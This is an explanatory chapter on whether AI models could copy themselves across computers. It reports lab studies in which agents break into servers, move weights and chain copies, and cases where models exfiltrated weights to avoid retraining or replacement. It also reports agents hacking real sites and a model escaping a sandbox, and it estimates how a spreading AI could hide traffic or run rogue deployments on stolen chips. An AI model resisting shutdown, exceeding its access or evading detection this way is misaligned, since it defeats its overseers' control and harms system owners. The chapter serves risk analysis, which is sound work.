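The best-known biological invasion began when 24 rabbits reached Thomas Austin's estate in Victoria, Australia, on Christmas Day 1859. He wanted them for hunting. By 1865, according to accounts from the time, he had killed about 20,000 on his land. Growth from 24 to 20,000 takes 9.7 doublings, so the population doubled, on average, at least once every seven or eight months.

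The rabbits then spread across the continent at up to about 100 kilometers a year in open country and much more slowly through wet forest. They had reached Western Australia by the mid-1890s, and within about fifty years of Austin's shipment they occupied most of the land that suited them.

An animal that walks to new territory cannot keep up exponential growth for long. Rabbits in the middle of the occupied area have other rabbits on every side, so only those near the edge can reach empty land. People sped up the rabbits' spread slightly by carrying them to new districts for sport. If the edge moves outward from a single point by 100 kilometers a year, the occupied area quadruples in the second year but grows by only 21 percent in the eleventh. A worm on the internet has no such edge, because almost every address is equally easy to reach.

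Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 kilometers long to keep rabbits out, but they had already crossed it before workers finished it in 1907. The hot, wet climate of northern Australia limited how far they spread. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which cut the population from perhaps 600 million to 100 million within two years. The survivors were more resistant, and their numbers partly recovered.

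The table compares the early growth of five of these replicators. The times for twenty doublings are only for comparison, since none of the three worms reached the million computers in the earlier example.

| Replicator | Early doubling time | Time for twenty doublings | What slowed or stopped the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 3 minutes | Jammed connections, then a lack of victims |
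| Code Red | 23 minutes | 8 hours | Few victims left, then a stop date in its program |
| Mirai | 75 minutes | 25 hours | Restarts and competing copies |
| COVID-19 in Europe, March 2020 | 3 days | 60 days | Changed behavior, later immunity |
| Rabbits on Austin's estate | 7 to 8 months | 12 to 13 years | Distance, climate, later disease |

### How far the comparison with an AI goes

In the dispute over physical limits, Slammer shows that a program with no body can spread around the world in minutes, faster than any person can respond, without robots or recruits. Slammer had no intelligence, so spreading that fast doesn't require any.

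But none of these replicators could plan. Apart from a few experimental worms that carry an AI model, worms follow fixed instructions. Simple mistakes by their programmers also weakened several of the worms above. Morris's worm overloaded the computers it infected, Code Red attacked an address that was easy to change, and WannaCry contained an off switch. A superintelligence would probably make fewer such mistakes and could correct them while spreading.

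Staniford and colleagues described in 2002 how a worm's author could speed up its early spread by preparing a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely victims before the release. A worm spends most of its time infecting the first few thousand computers. Growing from one infected computer to 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings, or about five hours at Code Red's pace. With the list, each copy would hand half of its remaining entries to the next computer it infected, so the worm could work through the whole list within seconds.

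They also described a worm that spreads slowly by hiding in normal traffic, which they thought could take over more than 10 million computers. Moore and colleagues add that a version of Slammer that stopped after ten minutes could have lain dormant on more than 75,000 computers, many of which nobody would ever have identified. An AI with a hidden aim might well prefer to spread quietly, so the fastest worms are a poor guide to what an AI would choose, even though they show what is possible on the internet.

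Most of the worms were also limited by a fixed number of vulnerable computers. Slammer exploited one flaw in one company's database software, and once it had infected the computers with that flaw, it could not spread further. An AI that could discover new flaws could increase the number of computers it was able to infect. Halstead and Righetti write that AI models became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If large worms are rare because they require elite exploits, an AI that can produce those exploits faces a much lower barrier than a human hacker does.

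In another respect, an AI would have far fewer vulnerable computers to spread to, because a large model needs expensive chips and a great deal of memory, while Slammer could run on almost any computer with the right software. The model's weights may also fill hundreds of gigabytes, around a billion times the size of Slammer's single packet. So the AI could not copy Slammer's method, although it might send out a small ordinary worm first and later move its weights to the few computers that could run them.

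The record is also biased toward replicators that succeeded. Johansmeyer's list includes only worms blamed for great damage, and nobody keeps a full list of the worms that died out soon after release. The first version of Code Red would be almost forgotten if a faster-spreading version had not followed it. Settlers had brought rabbits to Australia dozens of times before 1859 without starting an invasion on this scale, and in 2022 researchers used genetic data to trace most of the continent's wild rabbits to Austin's shipment.

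Ecologists have a rule of thumb that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, though mammals succeed much more often. There is no comparable figure for AIs. The first copy of the drug-research AI might land on a computer whose owner erases it the next morning, and we can't estimate how often that would happen from the history of successful worms.

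## Can AI models already copy themselves from computer to computer?

In laboratories, several AI models have set up working copies of themselves on other computers, and in 2026 some of them broke into those computers first. Nobody has reported an AI model spreading across the internet as the Slammer worm did.

Copying an AI model takes more than sending a single packet, as Slammer did. The drug-research AI would have to complete five steps:

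1. Find another computer powerful enough to run it.
2. Gain access to that computer, for example by breaking in or by renting it.
3. Move its weights there, along with the program that lets it act as an agent.
4. Start inference on unfamiliar hardware.
5. Have the new copy do all of this again.

Failure at any step ends the attempt. A model that succeeded at each step 80 percent of the time would complete all five in about a third of its attempts, so tests of single steps make replication look easier than it is.

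In most experiments so far, researchers told a model to copy itself and recorded how far it got. This measures the model's ability to replicate, but not its tendency to try. A person needs only that ability to release a model as a worm, but for a misaligned AI to spread on its own, it would also have to try without being told.

### The first tests

In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves. The researchers gave each system access to the target computer, so the systems could skip the first two steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 70 percent for one of the Fudan group's models, which has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

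The same year, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four skills: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a company's systems, installing a model on other computers, and keeping it running for a long time. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. That is a generous standard, and RepliBench scores the skills separately, so it doesn't show whether a model could use them all in a row. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models they tested was a credible threat yet, but that models were improving rapidly.

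### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together in more than 1,000 experiments. In the basic version, an agent started on a simulated computer that held a set of model weights. A second simulated computer ran a web application with one planted security flaw. The researchers gave the agent a single instruction to break in and set up a working copy of the model, then gave it no further help. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a test request from the agent.

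Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single data-center chip. It produced a working copy in 16 of 48 runs, or 33 percent. An older Qwen model with 122 billion parameters did so in 19 percent of runs.

The researchers gave the Claude and GPT models in the study the weights of the larger Qwen model to copy, because their developers keep the models' own weights private. The results show how well Claude and GPT can break into a computer and install a model there, but not whether either could steal its own weights, which the drug-research AI would have to do.

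Claude got much better at this task within a year. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16 percent, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 matched the small Qwen model at 33 percent. Each version of Opus had about 36 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a rise from 2 successes to 29 is far too large to be luck.

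The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Moved the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Even Claude Opus 4 broke in and took control of the target every time. Opus 4.5 was much better at moving the weights but could rarely get the copy to run, and Opus 4.6 usually could. The improvement was therefore in system administration work. The results provide little evidence about how the three versions compare at hacking, because the targets were too easy to reveal a difference.

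These percentages leave out runs where the model refused the task. The larger Qwen model refused 77 times out of 124 and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82. If refusals count as failures, the success rates fall to 7 percent for that Qwen model, 15 percent for GPT-5.4 and 72 percent for Opus 4.6. But refusals would do little to stop somebody who wanted to build a worm, because they often depended on how the researchers worded the request, and people can train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

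In some runs the agent worked out that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from the first computer. Nobody had suggested this. An open-weight model can therefore skip much of the third step, because its weights are already public. Developers of private models try to prevent anyone from taking the weights.

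The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 percent of their attacks on a second target, and the copies made there succeeded in 6 percent of their attacks on a third. At 6 percent, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce another, so the chain could continue if each copy can keep trying without anyone noticing.

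In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, installed a copy of itself and passed on the instruction. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. Each server had a different flaw, which the agent had to find for itself. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, while the last copy was still working and able to continue.

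They had also done a lot to make the chain possible. They chose the servers, planted the flaws, made sure each server had a suitable chip, and arranged for each copy to be able to find its next target under the same name. The chain was run only once, so the result can't show how often such a chain would succeed.

### Finding a different way into each machine

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from a team led from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that had to explore a network and find its own targets, whereas the Palisade agents already had their target's location. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single chip, and the team didn't retrain it.

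Their test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines standing in for servers, workstations and smart devices and running many versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness common in real companies, such as outdated software or a factory-set password. They released the worm from a single attacking machine, gave it no information about the network and let it run for seven days without intervening. Across 15 such runs, the worm took full control of an average of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on an average of 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chains of copies ran to seven generations.

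That is very slow compared with Slammer. The number of copies also rose at a roughly steady rate at first, not exponentially. But a network of 33 machines allows only about five doublings, which is too few to show how the worm would grow on a larger one.

The Toronto worm examined each machine, worked out an attack for it and tried another approach if that failed. Slammer and WannaCry could only use attacks written in advance, so patching the right flaws protected a computer from them completely. Patching one flaw would have closed one way in for the Toronto worm, but it could still have looked for others.

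The worm could also exploit flaws published after its model was trained. The researchers added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm look up public information about those flaws. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Slammer infected many computers through an old flaw, and a worm that can exploit a new one within days of its disclosure would find far more computers unpatched.

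Only 44 percent of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code. The worm made up for this by having its copies share the passwords they found and take turns attacking difficult machines until one got in. Several times, the worm rewrote part of its own program after an attack or copying attempt failed, so the researchers inspected the machines directly instead of relying on the worm's records.

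The main experiment tested only part of self-replication. To save on chips, the researchers ran the model for all the copies on shared hardware, so the worm copied its agent program from machine to machine but didn't have to copy the model's weights or start running the model. The researchers tested those steps separately on machines with their own chips, and the worm completed them in 22 of 32 attempts. They also designed the worm so that copies on machines too weak to run the model, such as smart devices, could send requests to a captured machine that could run it.

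Much of the worm's success also came from human engineering. The researchers built a program around the model that split each attack into stages, kept notes and supplied guidance on common weaknesses. The model kept making errors when installing the worm on new machines until the researchers gave it ready-made copying tools. It then succeeded on 88 percent of the machines it controlled. A superintelligence could presumably write such tools itself. For now, a criminal would have to build them, because Guan and colleagues have withheld theirs.

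### Copying models onto cheap home devices

The models in both of these studies need expensive chips, which most computers don't have. If a model could run on ordinary home electronics, many more devices would be vulnerable. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this possibility at Anthropic in October.

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15. The model ran, but very slowly. The researchers installed it themselves, so the test shows only that such hardware can run the model.

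In another test, a small model with 9 billion parameters tried to do the installing and got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware the researchers tested. Ordinary malware has trouble with this step because its author has to prepare for each kind of device in advance, whereas a model can read the error messages and try something else.

The researchers ran the full sequence on eight cloud computers that they had set up to behave like Android devices. They planted a worm on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight computers in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the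 individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, it installed a model with 8 billion parameters, and in the fifth trial it reached seven of the eight computers. The study found that models of that size can't yet manage the whole process, so the smaller model probably could not have kept spreading on its own. GLM-5.2 is far too big to run on a TV box.

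Zhou and Freeman forecast that if models with up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small models that spread by copying their own weights may be possible soon after. The forecast could be wrong if the last few steps are harder than the earlier ones.

One of their results suggests that the copies could also improve as they spread. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones, without any retraining.

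Very small models still make basic errors. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer. Saxton listed three devices the model could control and told it to refuse requests for any others. It followed most of his rules but tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. The test used only six prompts, and the model was a ninth the size of the one Anthropic used for the hardware test. Still, a worm that made the same kind of error, by trying to attack computers that don't exist, would not spread far.

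### How realistic were the targets?

Security experts have questioned how much the Anthropic study shows. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". In remarks that Nolan quotes, he pointed out that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

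Saxton notes that the study describes its results as an upper bound because of the open access, and that it includes the sentence "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". So Kurtzer's criticism applies more to the headlines than to the study's own account of its results. But the missing password is a serious gap, because gaining access is one of the five steps and the models hardly had to do it.

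The other two experiments did require break-ins, but their targets were also weak. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers had no web application firewall, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated attempts. Each server also stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. They answer that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that AI models are getting better at hacking anyway. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes a test that supports the second point. A preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos escaped from a closed environment and got onto the internet, though it did not copy its weights.

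Guan and colleagues give a similar answer. Every machine on their network was vulnerable, and none ran antivirus software or any active defense. They say they wanted to test how the worm reasons about realistic weaknesses, not whether it can find a few weak machines among many strong ones or hide from defenders. They see these as limits of their prototype, not of the kind of threat it represents.

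That answer is only partly convincing. A break-in and a copying step that each work in a laboratory could still fail when combined on a defended network, where a single clumsy attack may set off an alarm. The Toronto worm failed in more than half of its attempts to take control and relied on repeated attempts, which intrusion detection looks for. A more capable model would need fewer attempts, but none of the three experiments measured how many a defended network would allow.

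Weak targets are realistic in some settings, however, as Mirai showed. 华尔街见闻 describes a more recent example, Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that exceeded two million at its peak, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes and cheap routers. An AI looking for badly protected home electronics would find plenty. Servers with powerful AI chips are much rarer, and Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory. The objection about weak targets therefore applies more to models that need such servers than to models that could run on a TV box.

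### Do models try to copy themselves?

Kurtzer points out that the researchers told the programs to spread, which bears on whether models tend to copy themselves, not on whether they can. Models have sometimes tried to copy themselves without a direct instruction, but nearly always in situations that researchers had designed to elicit this behavior.

Air and colleagues summarize several of these cases. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given a chance to take its own weights, it did so in 35 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the setup, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. In another study that year, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. In a simulation, an older version of ChatGPT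 tried to copy itself to another drive when told it was being shut down, according to Futurism.

In a 2025 study, models managed a group of servers, and more than half of them tried to copy themselves when the work put them under pressure. This may be less worrying than it looks, because administrators routinely start extra copies of a program when a system is overloaded, and some of the models may have been doing their job too zealously. The result still matters for safety even if no model was trying to escape, because an agent that makes unauthorized copies to finish its work is harder to keep track of.

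Without such pressures, models don't seem to try to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may have no lasting motive to copy themselves. They warn that this could change as companies train agents for longer tasks, because avoiding shutdown and gathering resources are especially useful for long-term goals. Experiments so far have neither confirmed this theoretical prediction nor ruled it out.

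Leading companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's original policy treated the ability to self-replicate as a reason to introduce stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger them. OpenAI moved self-replication into a research category that doesn't delay a model's release.

### Outside the laboratory

AI agents have already broken into real computers without permission. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that a misunderstanding with an outside partner left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. The researchers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a separate incident, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software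 flaw to get online.

More cases involving OpenAI's agents came to light in September. According to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), researchers found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, among others. The researchers suggested that the agents might still have been active in recent weeks.

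These incidents answer part of the objection about weak targets, because the agents got into systems that nobody had prepared for them. But the reports describe break-ins, which cover only the first two of the five steps. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of a model setting up a working copy of itself on a stranger's computer outside a laboratory. The lack of reports is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened, because a copy that attacked nobody and used little electricity could run on a neglected server for a long time before the owner noticed.

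## What limits the growth of an AI that spreads over the internet?

An AI that spreads over a network doesn't need a body, but every copy still needs memory, chips and electricity. Most of these limits are easy to quantify.

### Moving the weights

Let *P* be the number of parameters in a model, *b* the number of bytes each one takes up and *r* the speed of the connection in bits per second. Sending the weights then takes

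t = 8Pb / r

seconds, where the 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with 122 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 244 gigabytes. At one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed in a data center, the transfer takes about 33 minutes.

The table compares this with the Slammer worm, a smaller model and a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, so the frontier model's two terabytes are an assumption, corresponding to a trillion parameters. The last column uses a typical upload speed for a home connection.

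| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | 0.15 thousandths of a second |
| 27-billion-parameter model | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| 122-billion-parameter model | 244 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 27 hours |
| Frontier model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 9 days |

An AI can shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model that Air and colleagues used took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. At that size, the transfer time would halve to 16 minutes.

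In the demonstration across four countries, the 27-billion-parameter model needed about 54 minutes to make each copy. If the connections ran at a gigabit per second, moving the weights took about seven of those minutes, and the model spent the rest breaking in, installing software and starting the new copy. Agents that broke in but didn't finish copying usually failed because the large file transfer timed out or because they ran out of room for their own notes and instructions.

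An agent that uses a company's hosted model can spread without copying the model's weights. The agent may consist of a few text files of instructions and notes, perhaps 50 kilobytes in total, which it can copy to another server in under a second. Each copy sends its requests to the same hosted model, so all the copies depend on accounts that the company can close.

### Traffic that gives a copy away

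Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, writes that internet providers might spot a spreading model, because very large files would be moving between devices that usually have no contact with each other. Air and colleagues list other signs, including network scanning, unusual chip activity, and inference programs that nobody remembers starting.

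These signs look more suspicious in some places than in others. Companies that work with AI move large models around and run inference all day, so one more transfer may not stand out. A television box that starts uploading gigabytes to unfamiliar addresses is much easier to spot. The agents in the Palisade experiments used several programs to send the weights, so defenders have no single pattern to look for.

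An AI could hide a transfer by slowing it down. Sending 244 gigabytes over thirty days takes about 0.75 megabits per second, less than many video calls use. But if each copy sends its weights to one computer at a time, the number of copies can double only once a month. Twenty doublings would take twenty months, as in the earlier example of the drug-research AI with poor connections.

### Large models and small ones

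The more capable a model is, the fewer computers can usually run it. Air and colleagues ran their 122-billion-parameter model on two H100s, Nvidia data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Their 27-billion-parameter model needed one chip of a slightly older type, and they point out that models of up to 40 billion parameters can run on the best consumer graphics cards. A two-terabyte model would need 25 H100s just to hold its weights. Very few people own that many, and those who do usually monitor how they are used.

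Home electronics are far more common, but they are slow. Saxton reports that the 15 television boxes in Anthropic's experiment produced 0.39 tokens (usually words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many thousands to break into a computer and fix whatever goes wrong.

This is why spreading across such devices would take days. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing a new device for inference would take a 9-billion-parameter model 28 to 51 hours and the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours. At 0.39 tokens per second, a model could write roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours.

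A much smaller model is faster but makes more mistakes. Saxton's one-billion-parameter model wrote about 13 tokens per second on a home computer with four gigabytes of memory, 33 times the speed of the television boxes, but it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. He also had a four-billion-parameter version ready, but he couldn't run it because it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had only 3 free.

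Small models might get around their limits by asking a large one for advice. Anthropic's researchers let Claude Opus 4.8 advise the 9-billion-parameter model, and according to Red Code it made no measurable difference. They tested only one pair of models on one kind of task, so the result doesn't rule the idea out.

The trade-off between reach and ability is also easing, because newer models can do more at the same size. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters made no working copies in the 25 Palisade runs where it attempted the task. Its successor, which is the same size, made four in 31 runs.

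Even so, millions of home devices together have little computing power. Kimwolf, the network of more than two million hijacked devices, would have had about as much as 40 H100s, according to Stanciuc. Air and colleagues estimate that renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour, so renting the equivalent of Kimwolf would cost $100 to $160 an hour.

An AI would therefore gain little reasoning ability by hijacking television boxes. It might still do so because its copies would be hard to remove. Zhou and Freeman point out that a network like this has no central point where somebody could shut it off.

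### From one machine to 75,000

Slammer infected about 75,000 computers. Growing from one copy to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, so the time depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to reach 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer's early pace | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| Every copy makes another at Palisade's pace | 54 minutes | 15 hours |
| Home devices, faster case | 2 days | 32 days |
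| Home devices, slower case | 5 days | 81 days |

Zhou and Freeman say only that the doubling time on home devices may be "days". The range of two to five days is illustrative and falls within the setup times Red Code reports. The table also leaves out the leveling off that the logistic model predicts as uninfected computers become scarce.

None of these AI figures is a forecast. The 54 minutes come from a single chain of three copies on prepared servers. On the internet, a copy would first have to find targets and then get past their defenses.

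Resistance can be added to the calculation in a simple way. Suppose each attempt takes 54 minutes whether or not it works, and a fraction *q* of attempts succeed. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1 + *q* per attempt instead of doubling, and the number of attempts needed to reach *N* copies is

n = ln N / ln(1 + q)

The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in a third of its runs on Palisade's first target. At that rate, reaching 75,000 copies would take 39 rounds of attempts, or about 35 hours. If only 6 percent of attempts succeeded, as on the third target in the longer chains, it would take 193 rounds, or a little over a week. Frequent failure slows exponential growth considerably but does not stop it, as long as the copies can keep trying.

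An AI that spreads over the internet would stop growing if it ran out of suitable computers. Servers with good enough chips are scarce, as Air and colleagues point out, and some of them are well defended. There may be fewer than 75,000 that the AI could get into, in which case the outbreak would end early, however quickly it began.

Cheap television boxes are plentiful enough for an AI to spread on, since they made up most of the devices in the Kimwolf botnet. But a 26-billion-parameter model needs 15 boxes to run each copy, so 75,000 infected boxes would run only 5,000 copies. Running 75,000 copies would take about 1.1 million boxes.

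### How many copies could the world's chips run?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described this kind of spread in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). As Air and colleagues summarize it, METR treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. The number of copies grows only while the agents gain computers faster than people shut them down, and it cannot exceed what the available chips can run.

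Epoch AI's estimates of the world's AI chips give a rough size for that ceiling. Epoch counts in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that estimate to January 2026 and adds that the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at around 20 million by May.

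Dividing 10 gigawatts by 15 million gives about two thirds of a kilowatt per H100 equivalent. The table uses this figure and the May total to show what an AI could run if it gained a small share of the world's capacity.

| Share of world capacity | H100 equivalents | Copies of a 122-billion-parameter model | Copies of a two-terabyte model | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1.3 megawatts |
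| 0.1% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 13 megawatts |
| 1% | 200,000 | 100,000 | 8,000 | 130 megawatts |

These counts are crude because they are based on 80 gigabytes of memory per H100 equivalent, the amount on a real H100, and some chips have much more. They also understate the number of agents. A copy on good chips can usually work on many conversations at once, so 800 copies of a frontier model might amount to tens of thousands of agents.

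The limit on the number of copies is also rising. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so a fixed share of that stock would have supported three times as many copies at the end of the year as at the start.

Getting even a small share would be difficult, because the chips have few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Several of these companies rent chips to the public, so an AI with money and a false identity could rent some of their capacity. But a company that discovered the fraud could close all the AI's accounts with it on the same day. If the other owners still hold 29 percent, they have about 6 million H100 equivalents, spread across many organizations whose security probably varies a lot.

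### Paying for computers

An AI that rents chips has to earn enough to pay for them. At the prices Air and colleagues give, one chip for the 27-billion-parameter model costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A copy that could do an ordinary remote job in a rich country would earn more than that and could pay for a second copy out of its first year's wages. It might earn even more through fraud. But the agent that ran Andon Labs' shop had made no profit by August.

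A two-terabyte model would cost much more to run, about $60 to $100 an hour for 25 H100s, or $550,000 to $880,000 a year. To cover that, it would have to work on many paid jobs at once or do something unusually valuable. Renting 0.01 percent of the world's capacity would cost around $44 million to $70 million a year. Large criminal groups have taken in that much, so it's possible, but they have had trouble spending the money without getting caught.

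An AI that steals computing power doesn't have to rent it, but the owner may notice the theft. The chips in a hijacked server may earn several dollars an hour, so the owner has a good reason to find out why they are busy. The owner of an idle television box is less likely to notice, but the box is also far less useful to the AI.

### Could a superintelligence run on stolen computers?

All these calculations use models of sizes that exist today. A skeptic can argue that a superintelligence would need far more power than any computer it could steal would use. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If computers need 1,000 times as much power as a brain to do the same thinking, an AI as able as one person draws 20 kilowatts, more than any home computer does. Each improvement in ability tends to take many times more computing power than the last, so the skeptic multiplies by another 1,000 for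 superintelligence and gets 20 megawatts, which few sites can supply.

The estimate of 20 kilowatts seems reasonable for a large model today, since the 25 H100s that hold a two-terabyte model would draw about 17 kilowatts by Epoch's figures. At €0.33 per kilowatt-hour, roughly the price for a German household, 20 kilowatts cost less than €7 an hour. The second factor of 1,000 is a guess, because nobody has built a superintelligence or knows how much computing power one would need.

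Suppose the guess is right. Twenty megawatts would power about 30,000 H100 equivalents, or 750 times the computing power of Kimwolf. Renting that many chips would cost between $660 million and $1.05 billion a year. The argument is therefore strong against the idea that a superintelligence could hide on other people's television boxes, and fairly strong against the idea that it could fund itself through small frauds. People who expect an AI to escape have three main replies.

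**Efficiency.** Chips and software both keep improving. If each became twice as efficient every 18 months, the same thinking would take about a thousandth of the power after seven and a half years (2^10 = 1,024), or 20 kilowatts instead of 20 megawatts. Nobody can be sure that either trend will last that long. An AI might also lower its power needs sooner by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Air and colleagues mention this as a way for an escaped frontier model to run on more modest hardware, but the smaller model would probably be less capable than the original.

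Efficiency gains would also help everyone else. If an escaped superintelligence could run on 20 kilowatts, companies and governments could run a thousand systems of similar ability on 20 megawatts. The escaped AI could survive more easily, but it would not necessarily be stronger relative to its opponents unless their systems shared its aims.

One model can run on several machines, as Anthropic's television boxes showed, and splitting the work sometimes makes it faster. Import AI (2025) describes software from the company Exo that divides a model's work between two different desktop computers. The first processes the prompt and the second writes the answer. The first sends its results for each layer of the model while it works on the next layer. A test with an 8-billion-parameter model took 2.3 seconds, 2.8 times faster than the second computer alone.

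Hijacked computers in different cities exchange data much more slowly than computers on one desk. Suppose the 15 television boxes were in 15 different homes and each took an extra 50 milliseconds to pass its results to the next. Every token has to go through all the boxes in turn, so the delays would add 0.75 seconds to the current 2.6 seconds per token, and the speed would fall from 0.39 to 0.30 tokens per second. A design in which the boxes exchanged data at every layer would be much slower still.

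An AI can avoid most of this delay by putting a complete copy of itself on each machine or small cluster and having the copies send one another text. A thousand tokens of English text is about four kilobytes, so even a poor connection is good enough. Many copies can share one large job, as about 950 copies of Claude did when they searched DNA databases.

Adding copies does not make each copy more capable. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI at HIM Business School, describes the Palisade result as "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". A large team of ordinary copies could do a great deal of hacking, fraud and research, but it might never solve a problem that required a single mind far more capable than any of them.

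An AI that already runs in a large data center has the right chips and enough electricity to start extra copies there, without its owner's knowledge and without sending anything over the internet. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls this a rogue deployment, meaning that copies of a model run outside the safeguards its developer relies on. It notes that an insider or an outside hacker could also set one up.

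More sites are large enough than the skeptic suggests. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that 86 sites held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Based on the May total, that is an average of about 100,000 H100 equivalents per site, which would draw nearly 70 megawatts. A 20-megawatt superintelligence could run at a site of that size, but it would use almost a third of the chips, and the owner would almost certainly notice.

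A smaller deployment would be easier to hide. If the drug-research AI ran at a site of average size and secretly took control of 1 percent of the chips, it could run 40 extra copies of a two-terabyte model. Those chips would otherwise rent for $22 million to $35 million a year, so somebody might well ask what they were doing. The copies would also all be in one building, where the owner could cut their power.

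## How much harm can be done through networks, and how soon?

An AI can damage a computer without copying its own weights onto it. A program that erases a disk can be a smaller file than a photograph, so an AI running in one building could send it to millions of machines. The memory and chips that limit how many copies of an AI can run do not limit this kind of attack.

### From infected computers to injured people

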